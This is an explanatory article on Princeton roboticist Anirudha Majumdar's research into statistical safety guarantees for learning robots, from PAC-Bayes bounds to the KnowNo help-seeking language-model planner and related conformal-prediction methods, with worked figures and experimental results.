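# Anirudha Majumdar on the safe deployment of robots driven by foundation models

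## Up to 2022: guarantees for robots that learn from data

Anirudha Majumdar is a roboticist at Princeton University who works on the safe deployment of robots that learn. Much of his recent work concerns robots that run on foundation models, the large neural networks that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. These networks include language models and vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. He argues that such robots need a rigorous measure of their own uncertainty. In *Robots That Know When They Don't Know*, a 2024 seminar at Carnegie Mellon University, he asked how to measure it so that robots "know when they don't know and can act accordingly". This position grew out of earlier work on the narrower problem of bounding the failure rate of a robot that has learned a single task.

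Majumdar earned a degree in mechanical engineering and mathematics from the University of Pennsylvania in 2011 and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT in 2016, then spent a year as a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford. He runs the Intelligent Robot Motion Lab at Princeton, and the seminar notice also listed him as a part-time research scientist at Google DeepMind. He is an associate professor of mechanical and aerospace engineering, and he and Aimy Wissa are the first two directors of the university's robotics initiative, according to Princeton Engineering's *Majumdar and Wissa are leading growth in ‘humanity-driven robotics’* (2026). His faculty page, Princeton Engineering's *Anirudha Majumdar*, gives his research interest as the control of agile machines such as drones "with formal guarantees on their safety and performance".

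### The problem of the next environment

A learning robot acts through a policy, a rule that turns what it senses into what it does. The policy is usually a neural network trained on examples. Engineers might train a drone's policy on a thousand simulated obstacle courses until the drone seldom crashes in them. Its training record alone does not show how often it will crash on a new course, because a flexible network can exploit accidental features of the courses it practised on, a problem called overfitting. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) noted in *PAC-Bayes Control* that robotics is highly prone to overfitting because its datasets are small compared with those for image classification. They also measured the problem on a simulated arm that learned to grasp from 2,000 objects. A network trained only to do well on those objects picked up about 78 percent of new ones, while the same network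 trained with a penalty against overfitting picked up 82 percent.

Overfitting can occur even when the new environments are of the same kind as the training environments. Distribution shift is a separate problem that arises when the robot is used in situations that differ from those it trained on, such as when a drone trained in still air has to fly in wind.

Majumdar wanted a statistical guarantee, meaning a proved bound on how often the system fails, valid under stated assumptions about the data. Control theory already had such proofs, but they typically required an explicit description of everything uncertain, and Majumdar and his two co-authors thought it unrealistic to write one for all the shapes a cluttered room might take. Other methods assumed convenient geometry, such as wide gaps between obstacles. The paper said that real environments rarely meet this condition, and cited a 2017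 article by Majumdar himself and the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake as an example of the approach. The National Science Foundation later funded the search for a replacement with a $400,000 early-career award running from 2021 to 2026. The award's abstract, reproduced on Grantome, included plans for talks with regulators about how to certify learning robots.

### The PAC-Bayes bound

The tool came from generalization theory, the branch of machine learning concerned with how well a model will do on data it has not seen. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The theory dealt with models that map one input to one output, such as an image to a label, whereas a robot makes a long chain of decisions that depend on each other. Majumdar and colleagues solved this problem by treating a whole environment as one input and the robot's entire run through it as one output. This works because flights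 through separately generated courses do not depend on each other.

Let a failed run cost 1 and a successful run cost 0. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √[ (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ]

The left side is the expected cost in new environments, which can't be measured directly. C_S(P) is the average cost over the N training environments. P is a probability distribution over policies; the robot draws a policy from it at random and runs that one. P₀, the "prior", is another distribution over policies, which the engineers must fix before they look at the training environments. It can encode a sensible first guess, such as gripping an object near its centre of mass, but the bound holds however bad the guess. KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved P away from P₀. A larger divergence loosens the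 bound, because the more closely training has fitted P to these particular environments, the weaker the evidence from its performance on them. δ is the accepted risk that the training sample was so unrepresentative that the inequality fails.

In an illustrative case, N = 1,000, KL = 10, δ = 0.01 and the training failure rate is 5 percent. The logarithm is about 8.75, so the numerator is about 18.75. Dividing by 2,000 and taking the square root gives about 0.097, so the bound is 5 + 9.7, or about 15 percent. With the other values unchanged, the bound would be about 8 percent for 10,000 environments and about 35 percent for 100. Majumdar and his co-authors used this formula in training, then computed their final figure from a tighter form of the same theorem, which gives about 10 percent in the illustrative case.

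Testing the robot in fresh environments and reporting the average gives an estimate of its performance but no ceiling on its failure rate, and training for a good average does not show how to avoid overfitting. The bound provided a ceiling, and its second term was the overfitting penalty that training should minimise. It was also computed from the same environments the robot learned from. A held-out test can provide a ceiling too. If the robot fails in 5 percent of a thousand fresh environments, a standard inequality gives a ceiling of about 10 percent at the same confidence. But those environments then cannot be used for training, which matters when data are scarce.

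These guarantees assume that the training environments and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. Nobody has to know the distribution, but the guarantee for a drone trained among cylinders covers only courses of cylinders generated in the same way. The 2018 paper also offers a weaker assumption, under which the test distribution may differ from the training one by up to a stated KL divergence. In a simulated case where the test obstacles tended to be larger, a policy trained on 5,000 environments had a guaranteed success rate of 80.3 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for an ordinary policy with no shift. The observed rate under the shift was about 91.8 percent. Somebody still has to state in advance how large the shift can be, and it is hard to see where that number would come from for a real building or street.

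### The 2020 results

In November 2020 Princeton Engineering's *Machine learning guarantees robots' performance in unknown territory* presented three papers from the lab. The first was the PAC-Bayes Control paper, which had by then appeared in a journal. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) took the prior from human demonstrations. A person with a 3D mouse spent about an hour showing a simulated arm 300 ways to grip mugs, and the researchers refined the result by training against the bound. In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) had the network choose among ready-made movements, such as a turn of a given sharpness, instead of setting motor commands directly.

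| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Observed in simulation | Observed on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone avoids cylinders | 1,000 | 88.6% | not reported | 90% (18 of 20) |
| Arm lifts mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Arm pushes boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 80%, 86.7%, 93.3% |
| Arm pushes boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Drone, ready-made movements | 4,000 | 78.5% | 81.6% | none |
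| Four-legged robot on slopes | 4,000 | 79.3% | 82.2% | none |

Unlike the percentages in the drone and mug rows, those in the last two rows describe the average share of a course covered. Veer and Majumdar scored each run by how far the robot got, so a drone that crashed near the end still scored well. Their method also set aside part of the training data to learn a good prior, which reduces the amount of data it saves over a plain held-out test.

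In simulation, every observed success rate was above its guarantee, as expected. The hardware trials also tested how the policies handled a small distribution shift, from the simulation they had trained in to real robots. For the drone, the team narrowed that gap by fitting the simulator to the aircraft's measured responses and giving the aircraft artificial depth readings computed from motion-capture data. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This is consistent with the guarantee (88.6 percent in the paper, 88.4 in Princeton's article) but doesn't confirm it, because a drone with a true success rate of 75 percent would do at least as well about one time in eleven.

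In the easy box-pushing task, two of the three hardware runs, of 15 boxes each, fell below the guaranteed success rate of 88.8 percent. Ren and colleagues reported this and suspected that the causes were imperfect images from the real depth camera and small differences in how the real arm moved. Princeton's article reported only one figure for the task, 93 percent, which matches the best of the three runs. The results don't contradict the theorem, which never covered the move from simulator to laboratory, but a buyer of such a robot would care about the laboratory figure.

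Majumdar told Princeton Engineering that the guarantees ranged from about 80 to 95 percent depending on the task, and that for a drone in a real environment "95% probably isn't good enough". Hongkai Dai of the Toyota Research Institute, who was not involved in the work, thought such guarantees were essential for self-driving cars and autonomous drones, where no training set can cover every scenario.

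### Noticing unfamiliar conditions and coming failures

By April 2022 the programme had widened to three strands, which Majumdar (2022) listed in *Generalization and Safety Guarantees for Learning-Based Control of Robots*, a set of slides on his National Science Foundation award: policies with guarantees, detecting unfamiliar conditions and predicting failure, and built-in assumptions that help a network generalize. The second strand concerns whether a robot can find out in time if a guarantee does not hold or is not enough.

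Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, used the bound on a policy's failure rate to detect changes in a robot's conditions. If a policy should fail at most 10 percent of the time in familiar conditions but keeps failing, the conditions have probably changed. When the failure rate over n trials exceeds the bound by τ, their first detector calculates that a result at least that bad would have a probability of at most exp(−2nτ²) in conditions no harder than training. With a 10 percent bound and three failures in three trials, that probability is less than 1 percent.

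In hardware tests, an arm trained on mugs was given bowls, and the detectors flagged the change after three bowls. They also flagged a fan blowing at about 5 metres per second across a drone's path, although the depth images that guided the drone did not show the wind. A simulated test in which the obstacles differed from those in training but were no harder to avoid may be more telling. Two standard detectors, which look for unusual network outputs, raised the alarm on 100 and 98.6 percent of the test sets, while the lab's did so on 0.1 percent. The drawback is that the robot has to perform badly before the lab's method can detect a problem. That is tolerable with a missed grasp but much less so with a collision, and the lab named detection from predicted costs as a next step.

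A year later, in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to monitor the robot's camera images and raise an alarm before a failure, with a PAC-Bayes bound on the network's error rate. A single error rate was a poor target because if seven runs in eight succeed, a predictor that always forecasts success is wrong only 12.5 percent of the time but misses every failure. So they derived separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, which let an engineer trade one against the other.

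Their drone needed half a second to stop, so a useful alarm had to come ten camera frames ahead. In the harder of two settings, where some obstacles were hidden behind others, the unaided policy crashed in about half of simulated runs, and the bound on the predictor's error rate was 15.4 percent. The predictor gave two false alarms in 15 real flights in that setting and one in 15 flights in the easier setting, and it missed no failures in either. The lab also ran 30 trials with each of three policies on a grasping arm. For one policy, the observed error rate of 13.3 percent slightly exceeded the bound of 13.0 percent. That gap means little with so few trials, and the lab also pointed to differences between real and simulated camera images.

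Farid and colleagues preferred this kind of bound to one from conformal prediction, the calibration method that the lab would soon apply to language-model planners. Their reason was that a conformal guarantee holds on average over possible datasets, and a team with one dataset may have an unlucky one. Their own approach kept the same-distribution assumption, and they had tried it only on short tasks with policies that failed fairly often. They conceded that a meaningful guarantee for a policy that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time might take a very large number of training samples. In most of the paper, an alarm makes the robot fall back on a safe action, such as hovering or landing. They also suggested that in settings like a factory, the robot could ask a human supervisor for help.

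## 2023: language-model planners that ask for help

By 2023 roboticists were using language models as planners, which turn an instruction into a sequence of steps for a robot to carry out. A language model lets people give orders in ordinary words, and it has general knowledge that a policy trained on a single task lacks. But it also produces wrong plans as fluently as right ones. In Princeton Engineering's *How do you make a robot smarter?*, adapted from an earlier news story, Majumdar warned that "blindly following plans generated by an LLM" (a large language model) could make robots unsafe or untrustworthy, and said that such robots need to know when they don't know.

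The lab had mentioned asking a person for help only in passing in 2022, but in 2023 it made this the core of its method. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presented KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know". The paper had fourteen authors from Princeton and Google DeepMind, with Allen Ren as lead author and Majumdar as senior author.

Their standard example is a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. The planner might not account for the danger of microwaving metal, a gap in knowledge that a better model could avoid. But if both bowls were plastic, more knowledge would not help the planner determine which one the person meant. The basic reason for the robot to ask is that only the person can supply that information.

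Ren and colleagues set two goals, which they jointly called "uncertainty alignment". The robot should get enough help to reach a success rate chosen by the user, and it should need as little help as possible to do so, because a robot that asks about everything is of little use. Earlier language-model planners either never asked or relied on carefully written prompts to decide when to ask, so the user had no control over the success rate.

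### Turning a plan into a multiple-choice question

One measure of a planner's confidence is the probability that the language model assigns to the sentence describing the next step. This is the product of the probabilities of successive words or word fragments, so longer sentences tend to score lower regardless of their merit. Two wordings of the same action also split the probability between them. KnowNo avoids both problems by having the model write a multiple-choice question and then answer it.

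In most of the experiments, an object detector first lists the objects in view. The model receives this list as text, along with the instruction and a few examples from other scenes, and writes four different candidate actions. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the order and prompts the model to reply with a single letter. The software then reads the probability the model assigns to each of the five letters.

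Ren and colleagues compared this multiple-choice method with scoring whole sentences. In the simulated tasks where the options varied most in length, the robot needed help in 79 percent of cases with the letter probabilities and in every case with the sentence probabilities. Correcting the sentence scores for length made no difference, which suggested to them that the multiple-choice form also makes the model's confidence scores more accurate.

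### Setting the cut-off

The letter probabilities may still not match how often the model is right. Answers that a model gives a 90 percent probability can be wrong half the time. Conformal prediction corrects for this by using held-out examples to turn a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data.

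Let f be the model's probability for an option and ε the failure rate that the user will accept. The procedure is as follows.

1. Collect N scenarios of the kind the robot will meet, and have a person mark the correct option in each. This is the calibration set.
2. Give each scenario the score 1 − f(correct option). A score near 1 means that the model gave the right answer almost no probability.
3. Take the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/N quantile of these scores and call it q̂. In other words, sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
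4. In a new scenario, keep every option with f ≥ 1 − q̂. These options form the prediction set.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The proof that this works assumes that the N calibration scenarios and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. If there are no ties, the new scenario's score is equally likely to hold any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. The prediction set contains the correct option exactly when that score is among the lowest ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉. The probability of this, called the coverage, is ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/(N+1), which is at least 1 − ε, and ties can only raise it.

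This argument holds even if the model is bad. But Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that if the scores are random noise, the prediction sets are random collections of answers, large enough to contain the right one at the promised rate but useless for choosing between them. A robot using such a model would have to ask a question nearly every time.

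When a person is available to answer, the coverage guarantee extends to the task itself. If the prediction set contains only the right option, the robot carries it out. If the set also contains other options, the person picks the right one. If the right option is "not listed", the person states the correct action. The robot therefore fails only when the set leaves out the right option, provided that the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen step.

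The lab had earlier objected that conformal guarantees hold only on average over possible calibration sets. Ren and colleagues addressed this by making the calibration stricter, so that the guaranteed rate holds for 99 percent of the calibration sets a team might draw. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85 percent, their formula requires calibrating for about 89 percent. This lowers the cut-off, so the robot asks for help more often.

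### Two bowls and a rotten apple

For example, suppose that N = 400 and ε = 0.15. Then (N+1)(1−ε) is 340.85, so q̂ is the 341st lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.45 and the metal bowl 0.40 for the microwave instruction, both pass, so the robot asks which one the person means. Ren and colleagues give a similar example, with probabilities of 0.44 and 0.41 and a cut-off of 0.21.

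In another of their examples, an apple and a dirty sponge are on the counter. The user says "it is rotten" and asks the robot to dispose of it. "It" could refer to either object, but only the apple can rot, and the model assigns 0.56 to putting the apple in the compost bin. The next option, putting the sponge in the landfill bin, gets 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.3, only the apple option remains, so the robot acts without asking. If the user demanded a lower failure rate and the cut-off fell to 0.15, the sponge option would also enter the set and the robot would ask.

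A robot using KnowNo may not ask for help even when an instruction is ambiguous. In one kitchen scenario, the user asked the robot to put "the soda" in "the drawer" when there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo kept only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the user wanted. Ren and colleagues cited this as a sign of the model's bias towards top drawers. The guarantee allows the robot to choose wrongly in such cases, as long as it fails in no more than a fraction ε of all scenarios. A later method, *Introspective Planning*, is designed to make the model's uncertainty better match the task's actual ambiguity.

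### Plans with several steps

A robot that sorts three objects has to choose three times, and the errors accumulate. If each prediction set contained the right option 85 percent of the time and the errors were independent, all three sets would do so only about 61 percent of the time. The assumption behind the proof also fails, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

KnowNo deals with this by treating a whole run as a single example, much as the PAC-Bayes work treated a whole environment as a single input. For each calibration run, it finds the lowest probability the model gave to the correct option at any step, and subtracts it from 1 to get the run's score. If the probabilities are 0.80, 0.35 and 0.60, the score is 0.65. KnowNo then sets the cut-off from these scores in the usual way.

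In use, the robot can't see later steps in advance, but it can apply the same cut-off one step at a time. The lowest probability given to a correct option in a run passes the cut-off exactly when the probabilities of all the correct options do, so every prediction set will include the correct option in at least a fraction 1 − ε of runs. Calibration assumes that every earlier step was right. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the robot and its helper stay on the correct path until a prediction set first omits the right option, and the calculation already counts any run where that happens as a failure.

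A simpler solution would divide the permitted error among the steps, for instance by allowing 5 percent for each of three steps. Others had used this kind of bound for robots moving among obstacles, but Ren and colleagues considered it too conservative. They also covered tasks with several acceptable answers, such as bringing either of two sodas to someone who wants one. For these tasks, the calibration uses the acceptable option with the highest probability, and the person must choose the highest-ranked acceptable option from the robot's list.

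### How often the robots succeeded and how often they asked

Most of the experiments used PaLM-2L, a Google language model, with 400 calibration scenarios for each setting. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones.

The main baseline, Simple Set, uses the same letter probabilities but treats them as accurate. It adds options from most to least likely until their total probability exceeds the target. In the rotten-apple case with a target of 85 percent, it would need three options (0.56, 0.20 and 0.12) and so would ask an unnecessary question. Another baseline, Ensemble Set, asks the model the same question 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counts the answers. Two others rely on the model's stated uncertainty. Prompt Set asks it to list the plausible options, and Binary asks it whether it is certain.

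A simulated arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to" the bowl, when the user had a particular side in mind). With a target success rate of 85 percent and 200 trials per method in each setting, KnowNo came closest to the target overall. It asked for help in 18 percent of cases with vague objects, 69 percent with vague positions and 79 percent with vague numbers. At some success levels it needed up to 24 percent less help than Simple Set, and the difference was largest in the most ambiguous tasks.

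Prompt Set did worst, completing only 35 percent of the tasks with vague positions. Binary did well at certain success levels, but users can't set it to target others. Ensemble Set could also match a high success rate with little help, but it took 20 times as much computation. In some scenarios, the model missed the right option in all 20 attempts, so asking for more help could not fix the error.

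The tests on real robots compared KnowNo with Simple Set and with a robot that always took the most likely option. In the first test, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates to suit a simulated user who liked healthy food, and the planner had information about only some of the user's tastes. In the second test, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen, fetching items, putting them in drawers or sorting them into bins.

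| Task | Method | Target setting | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting food | No help | none | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 76% | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
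| Kitchen | No help | none | 62% | 51% | never |

The researchers lowered Simple Set's target setting until its plans were right as often as KnowNo's in simulation, so that they could compare only how much help each method asked for. When they left the setting at 75 percent in the sorting task, Simple Set asked for help on 87 percent of steps.

Asking for help greatly increased the share of correct plans, from 41 to 76 percent in the sorting task and from 62 to 87 percent in the kitchen. The match with the target is weaker evidence, because the sorting figures come from 50 trials per method and have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. In the kitchen, the robot completed 76 percent of tasks against a target of 85 percent, because the guarantee covers only the choice of action and the robot carried out only about 86 percent of its chosen actions successfully. In another test, with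 a two-armed robot and only ambiguous instructions, the robot chose correctly 84 percent of the time against a target of 85 percent and asked for help in 92 percent of cases.

Ambiguous instructions explain only part of the high help rates. The kitchen instructions were spread evenly over seven types, four of which needed no clarification because the meaning was clear or more than one object would do. A perfect planner would therefore have asked for help in at most three-sevenths of cases, or about 43 percent. KnowNo asked in 67 percent, so in roughly a quarter of the trials it must have asked a question that an attentive human assistant would not have needed to ask.

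### The case for the method

Majumdar presented KnowNo in two talks that year. In *Generalization Theory for Language-Instructed Robots*, a workshop talk at the 2023 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, Majumdar argued that the method works without retraining the language model and could "complement and scale with the growing capabilities of foundation models". These claims also appear in the joint paper, along with claims that the user can choose the error rate and that the robot keeps its requests for help low.

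The experiments support the claim about retraining. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on their scenarios, it overfitted even with thousands of examples. But KnowNo still needs access to its language model's probabilities and a few hundred labelled scenarios for each setting.

The team also ran the kitchen planner with two other models, without the physical robot. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the options labelled D and E. KnowNo still chose correctly 87 percent of the time with this model, but it had to ask for help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent for PaLM-2L. A better model can therefore mean fewer questions at the same success rate. A version of PaLM-2L with extra training to follow instructions cut the average prediction set from 2.22 options to 1.86 but left the help rate at 67 percent.

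That result fits the theory's guarantee about minimal help, which is that conformal prediction gives the smallest average number of options for the chosen coverage if the model's probabilities are accurate. A user would probably care more about how often the robot interrupts, and shortening a list from four options to two doesn't prevent an interruption. Ren and colleagues left minimising the rate of interruptions for later work.

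The abstract of the workshop talk matches that of the paper almost word for word, except that it replaces statistical guarantees on "task completion" with statistical guarantees on "generalization". Majumdar was presenting the language-model work as a continuation of his earlier question of how a robot will perform in situations it has not met before. He made the link explicit at Stanford in October 2023, where he described conformal prediction and generalization theory as two tools for the same purpose and presented KnowNo alongside the lab's work on vision-based navigation and manipulation. He complained there that learning-based systems "lack any formal assurances" in new situations, and mentioned the unsafe outcomes that hallucinated plans can cause.

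Princeton Engineering's news article also discussed safety but left out the theory, mentioning neither conformal prediction nor a guarantee. It explained the adjustable error rate with the example of a surgical robot, for which a user would set a much lower error tolerance than for a robot that tidies a living room. The promised rate depends on new scenarios coming from the same distribution as the calibration set, but neither the article nor the two abstracts mentioned this condition.

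The adjustment is also harder than the surgical example suggests. By the stricter of the paper's two formulas, a team that wanted a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would need at least about 4,600 calibration scenarios. With that minimum number, the cut-off would depend entirely on the scenario in which the model gave the right answer its lowest probability. Unless that probability was still fairly high, the robot would keep nearly every option and ask for help at nearly every step.

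## From 2024: what the guarantees leave out, and how robot safety relates to AI alignment

Majumdar gave the talk *Robots That Know When They Don't Know* at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Georgia Tech. In the 2023 Stanford abstract, he credited deep learning with the recent advances in robotics. By the October 2024 Carnegie Mellon abstract, he credited foundation models, and he wrote that current systems "lack any rigorous assurances when required to generalize to novel scenarios". One of his examples was a perception system that fails to identify or locate an unfamiliar object. He used the same abstract for the Georgia Tech lecture, whose recording dates from January 2025.

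The word "novel" is ambiguous, because his theorems cover new scenarios only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The theorems cover a familiar kind of kitchen with the objects in new places, but they may not cover a kitchen with a gas hob if every calibration kitchen had an electric one.

### Conditions of the KnowNo guarantee

The guarantee for KnowNo, the lab's help-seeking planner, also assumes correct perception, successful execution, and faithful answers from the helper, which Ren and colleagues listed as limitations. If an object detector reports a metal bowl as plastic, the planner can be confident but wrong. In the kitchen trials, where the robot asked for help about two-thirds of the time, a helper who answered one question in twenty wrongly would have lowered the success rate by up to about 3 percentage points.

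Ren and colleagues imagined a robot collecting its calibration data in the user's home, with the user stating what they had meant each time. This would reduce the mismatch between calibration and use, but 400 labelled scenarios is a lot to ask of a household, and the household may change afterwards.

KnowNo's guarantee also covers task success rather than safety. Bringing the wrong drink and starting a fire each count as one failure, and carrying out a harmful request as intended counts as a success.

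### Obstacles that the robot fails to see

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024), with Majumdar as senior author, addressed perception for a four-legged robot that had to cross a room without hitting any chairs. A pre-trained network drew a box around each chair it detected, and a planner steered the robot around the boxes. But the boxes were sometimes too small or in the wrong place.

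Dixit and colleagues scored each calibration room on its worst viewpoint. The score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover every chair from every position in the room (in practice, from a fixed sample of positions). Conformal prediction then uses the scores from about 400 rooms to find an enlargement that will be enough in a new room at the chosen rate, whichever route the robot takes. If the errors were measured only along the robot's route through each calibration room, the guarantee would not hold, because larger boxes change the route and the robot then sees the chairs from angles that the calibration did not cover.

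For a target of 85 percent, the boxes grew by 0.73 metres on each side, which could block much of an eight-metre-square room. The robot reduces the blocked space by combining its views. If the guarantee holds, the chairs lie inside the enlarged boxes from every viewpoint, so the robot can treat only the overlap as occupied, and the overlap shrinks as it walks.

In 30 real layouts with four to eight chairs each, the robot avoided collisions 90 percent of the time. When the researchers calibrated for the average viewpoint instead of the worst one, the enlargement was only 0.02 metres and the robot hit a chair in half of the layouts. This is good evidence for using the worst viewpoint, but the evidence that the robot meets its 85 percent target is weaker. A robot that avoids collisions only 80 percent of the time would do at least as well in 30 trials about one time in eight. The theorem also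 did not strictly cover the real room, because the team had calibrated the system in simulation.

This guarantee relates more directly to harm than KnowNo's, because it concerns collisions. But it assumes that obstacles stay still, so it does not cover moving people or pets. Dixit and colleagues named moving agents as a next step.

### Looking further instead of asking

A robot may also be uncertain because it has not yet seen enough. If someone sends it to check whether the stove is off, it can't get the answer by asking that person. *Explore until Confident* (Ren, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which Majumdar also co-authored, used conformal prediction to decide when such a robot should stop looking.

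The robot moves through a building and takes a picture at each stop. A vision-language model assigns a probability to each of four possible answers and rates how relevant the view is to the question. The score for an answer is the relevance multiplied by (probability − 1), and the robot discards any answer whose score falls below a calibrated cut-off. For example, if the model gives an answer a probability of 0.1 in a view with a relevance of 0.9, the score is −0.81 and the robot may discard that answer. If the view is a blank wall with a relevance of 0.05, the same probability gives a score of −0.045, so the robot will probably keep the answer. The robot never restores a discarded answer, and it stops exploring when only one is left.

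The researchers calibrated the method on 300 simulated scenarios and tested it on 200 others. It answered 58 percent of the questions correctly while using about 71 percent of the permitted steps. A robot that stopped once a view seemed relevant enough needed about 85 percent of the steps to reach the same accuracy. On a real robot, both methods answered four of six questions correctly, and the calibrated method took fewer steps on two of the six.

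Success levelled off at around 60 percent even when the robot used all its steps, mostly because the model misjudged views that contained the answer. Conformal prediction could not correct this. In KnowNo, a set of two or three options can still lead to success because a person chooses among them. This robot has no one to choose for it, so it has to guess if it runs out of steps with several answers left. A better model would help, but the team could not use GPT-4V, which they considered the best available, because it did not provide the answer probabilities the method needs.

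### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even when all the assumptions hold, the success rate depends partly on which calibration scenarios a team happens to draw. If no scores are tied, the coverage from a particular set follows a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − l and l, where l is (N + 1)ε rounded down. For N = 400 and ε = 0.15, l is 60 and the distribution is Beta(341, 60). Its mean is 341/401, or 85.0 percent, and its standard deviation is

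√[ (341 × 60) / (401² × 402) ] ≈ 0.0178

or about 1.8 percentage points. Roughly two-thirds of teams would get a coverage between 83 and 87 percent, and about one in a hundred would get less than 81 percent. With 100 scenarios, the standard deviation would be about 3.5 points. KnowNo's stricter calibration allows for this spread.

A larger problem is that an 85 percent success rate is far too low if the failures can injure someone, and very low failure rates are hard to establish from samples. If a robot fails once in 10,000 runs on average, its chance of completing n independent runs without a failure is 0.9999ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs enough successful runs to bring this probability down to 0.05:

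n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

That means about 30,000 runs without a failure. At five minutes per run, the test would take 2,500 hours, or more than three months of continuous operation. If the robot failed once, the total would rise to about 47,000 runs. Calibrating KnowNo for a failure rate that low would take at least 46,000 labelled scenarios.

### Needless questions and unsafe actions

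*Introspective Planning*, by Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton, measured how often KnowNo asks needless questions and proposed a remedy. The researchers argued that success and help rates are not enough to judge a planner. If a user asks for a soda and the robot asks whether they want Coke, Sprite or an apple, KnowNo's measures would count this as a success, although the question shows that the robot has misunderstood the request.

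In their method, people first mark the acceptable actions in a few hundred example tasks, and the language model explains why those actions are right. When the robot gets a new instruction, the software adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. The model then reasons about the new case before it chooses. The robot can act on the model's direct answer or apply conformal prediction to its probabilities, as KnowNo does. The researchers compared the methods on 200 household tasks with an emphasis on safety, using GPT-4 Turbo and a target success rate of 85 percent for the two calibrated methods.

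| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, calibrated | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked needlessly, among clear tasks | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Wrong, among cases where the robot was certain | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Certain about an unsafe action | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The reduction in needless questions is large, but the differences in unsafe actions are too small to mean much, since 1.0 and 1.5 percent of 200 tasks are two and three cases.

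KnowNo chose the wrong action in more than a third of the cases where it was certain enough to act without a person's help. This is consistent with its guarantee, which covers all tasks together, including the many in which a person chooses the action. The error rate can therefore be much higher in the tasks that the robot handles alone, where nobody checks its choice.

The last column is also awkward for Majumdar's approach, because the uncalibrated version did better than both calibrated ones on every measure except how often it asked for help. The uncalibrated version has no guarantee, and a user cannot set its success rate, but a household would probably still prefer it given these figures. Liang, Zhang and Fisac acknowledged the gap as a limitation of their calibrated method.

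Fisac's group, Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory, says on its website that "safety means more than a low probability of failure". It wants to know that a system will foresee and avoid hazards before they cause harm. This is a stronger demand than a limit on the failure rate, and it is easier to meet for some hazards than for others. Engineers can calculate whether a moving robot still has room to stop, but they have no comparable equation for working out which bowl a user means.

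The two approaches can also work together. The planner in *Perceive With Confidence* rejects any action that could make a collision unavoidable. This filter prevents collisions with stationary obstacles if the robot's map is right, and the statistical guarantee limits how often the map is wrong. Dixit and colleagues based their safety argument partly on a result from Fisac and two co-authors.

### Robot safety as an alignment problem

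In AI research, alignment usually means making systems act according to human values while remaining helpful. The KnowNo paper's "uncertainty alignment" is narrower. It concerns only how often the robot succeeds and how much help it needs, and it takes the user's wishes as given.

AI at Princeton's announcement for a symposium on 4 November 2024, *Princeton Symposium on Safe Deployment of Foundation Models in Robotics* (2024), described a challenge of "ensuring the safety and alignment of robotic systems" and attributed it to the black-box nature of the models. A secondary account credits Majumdar and the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora with organising the event, but the announcement is unsigned and names neither of them, so its wording is weak evidence of Majumdar's opinion. Neither the announcement nor the abstract of his talk mentions regulation or catastrophic risk, but this doesn't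 show what he thinks about either subject.

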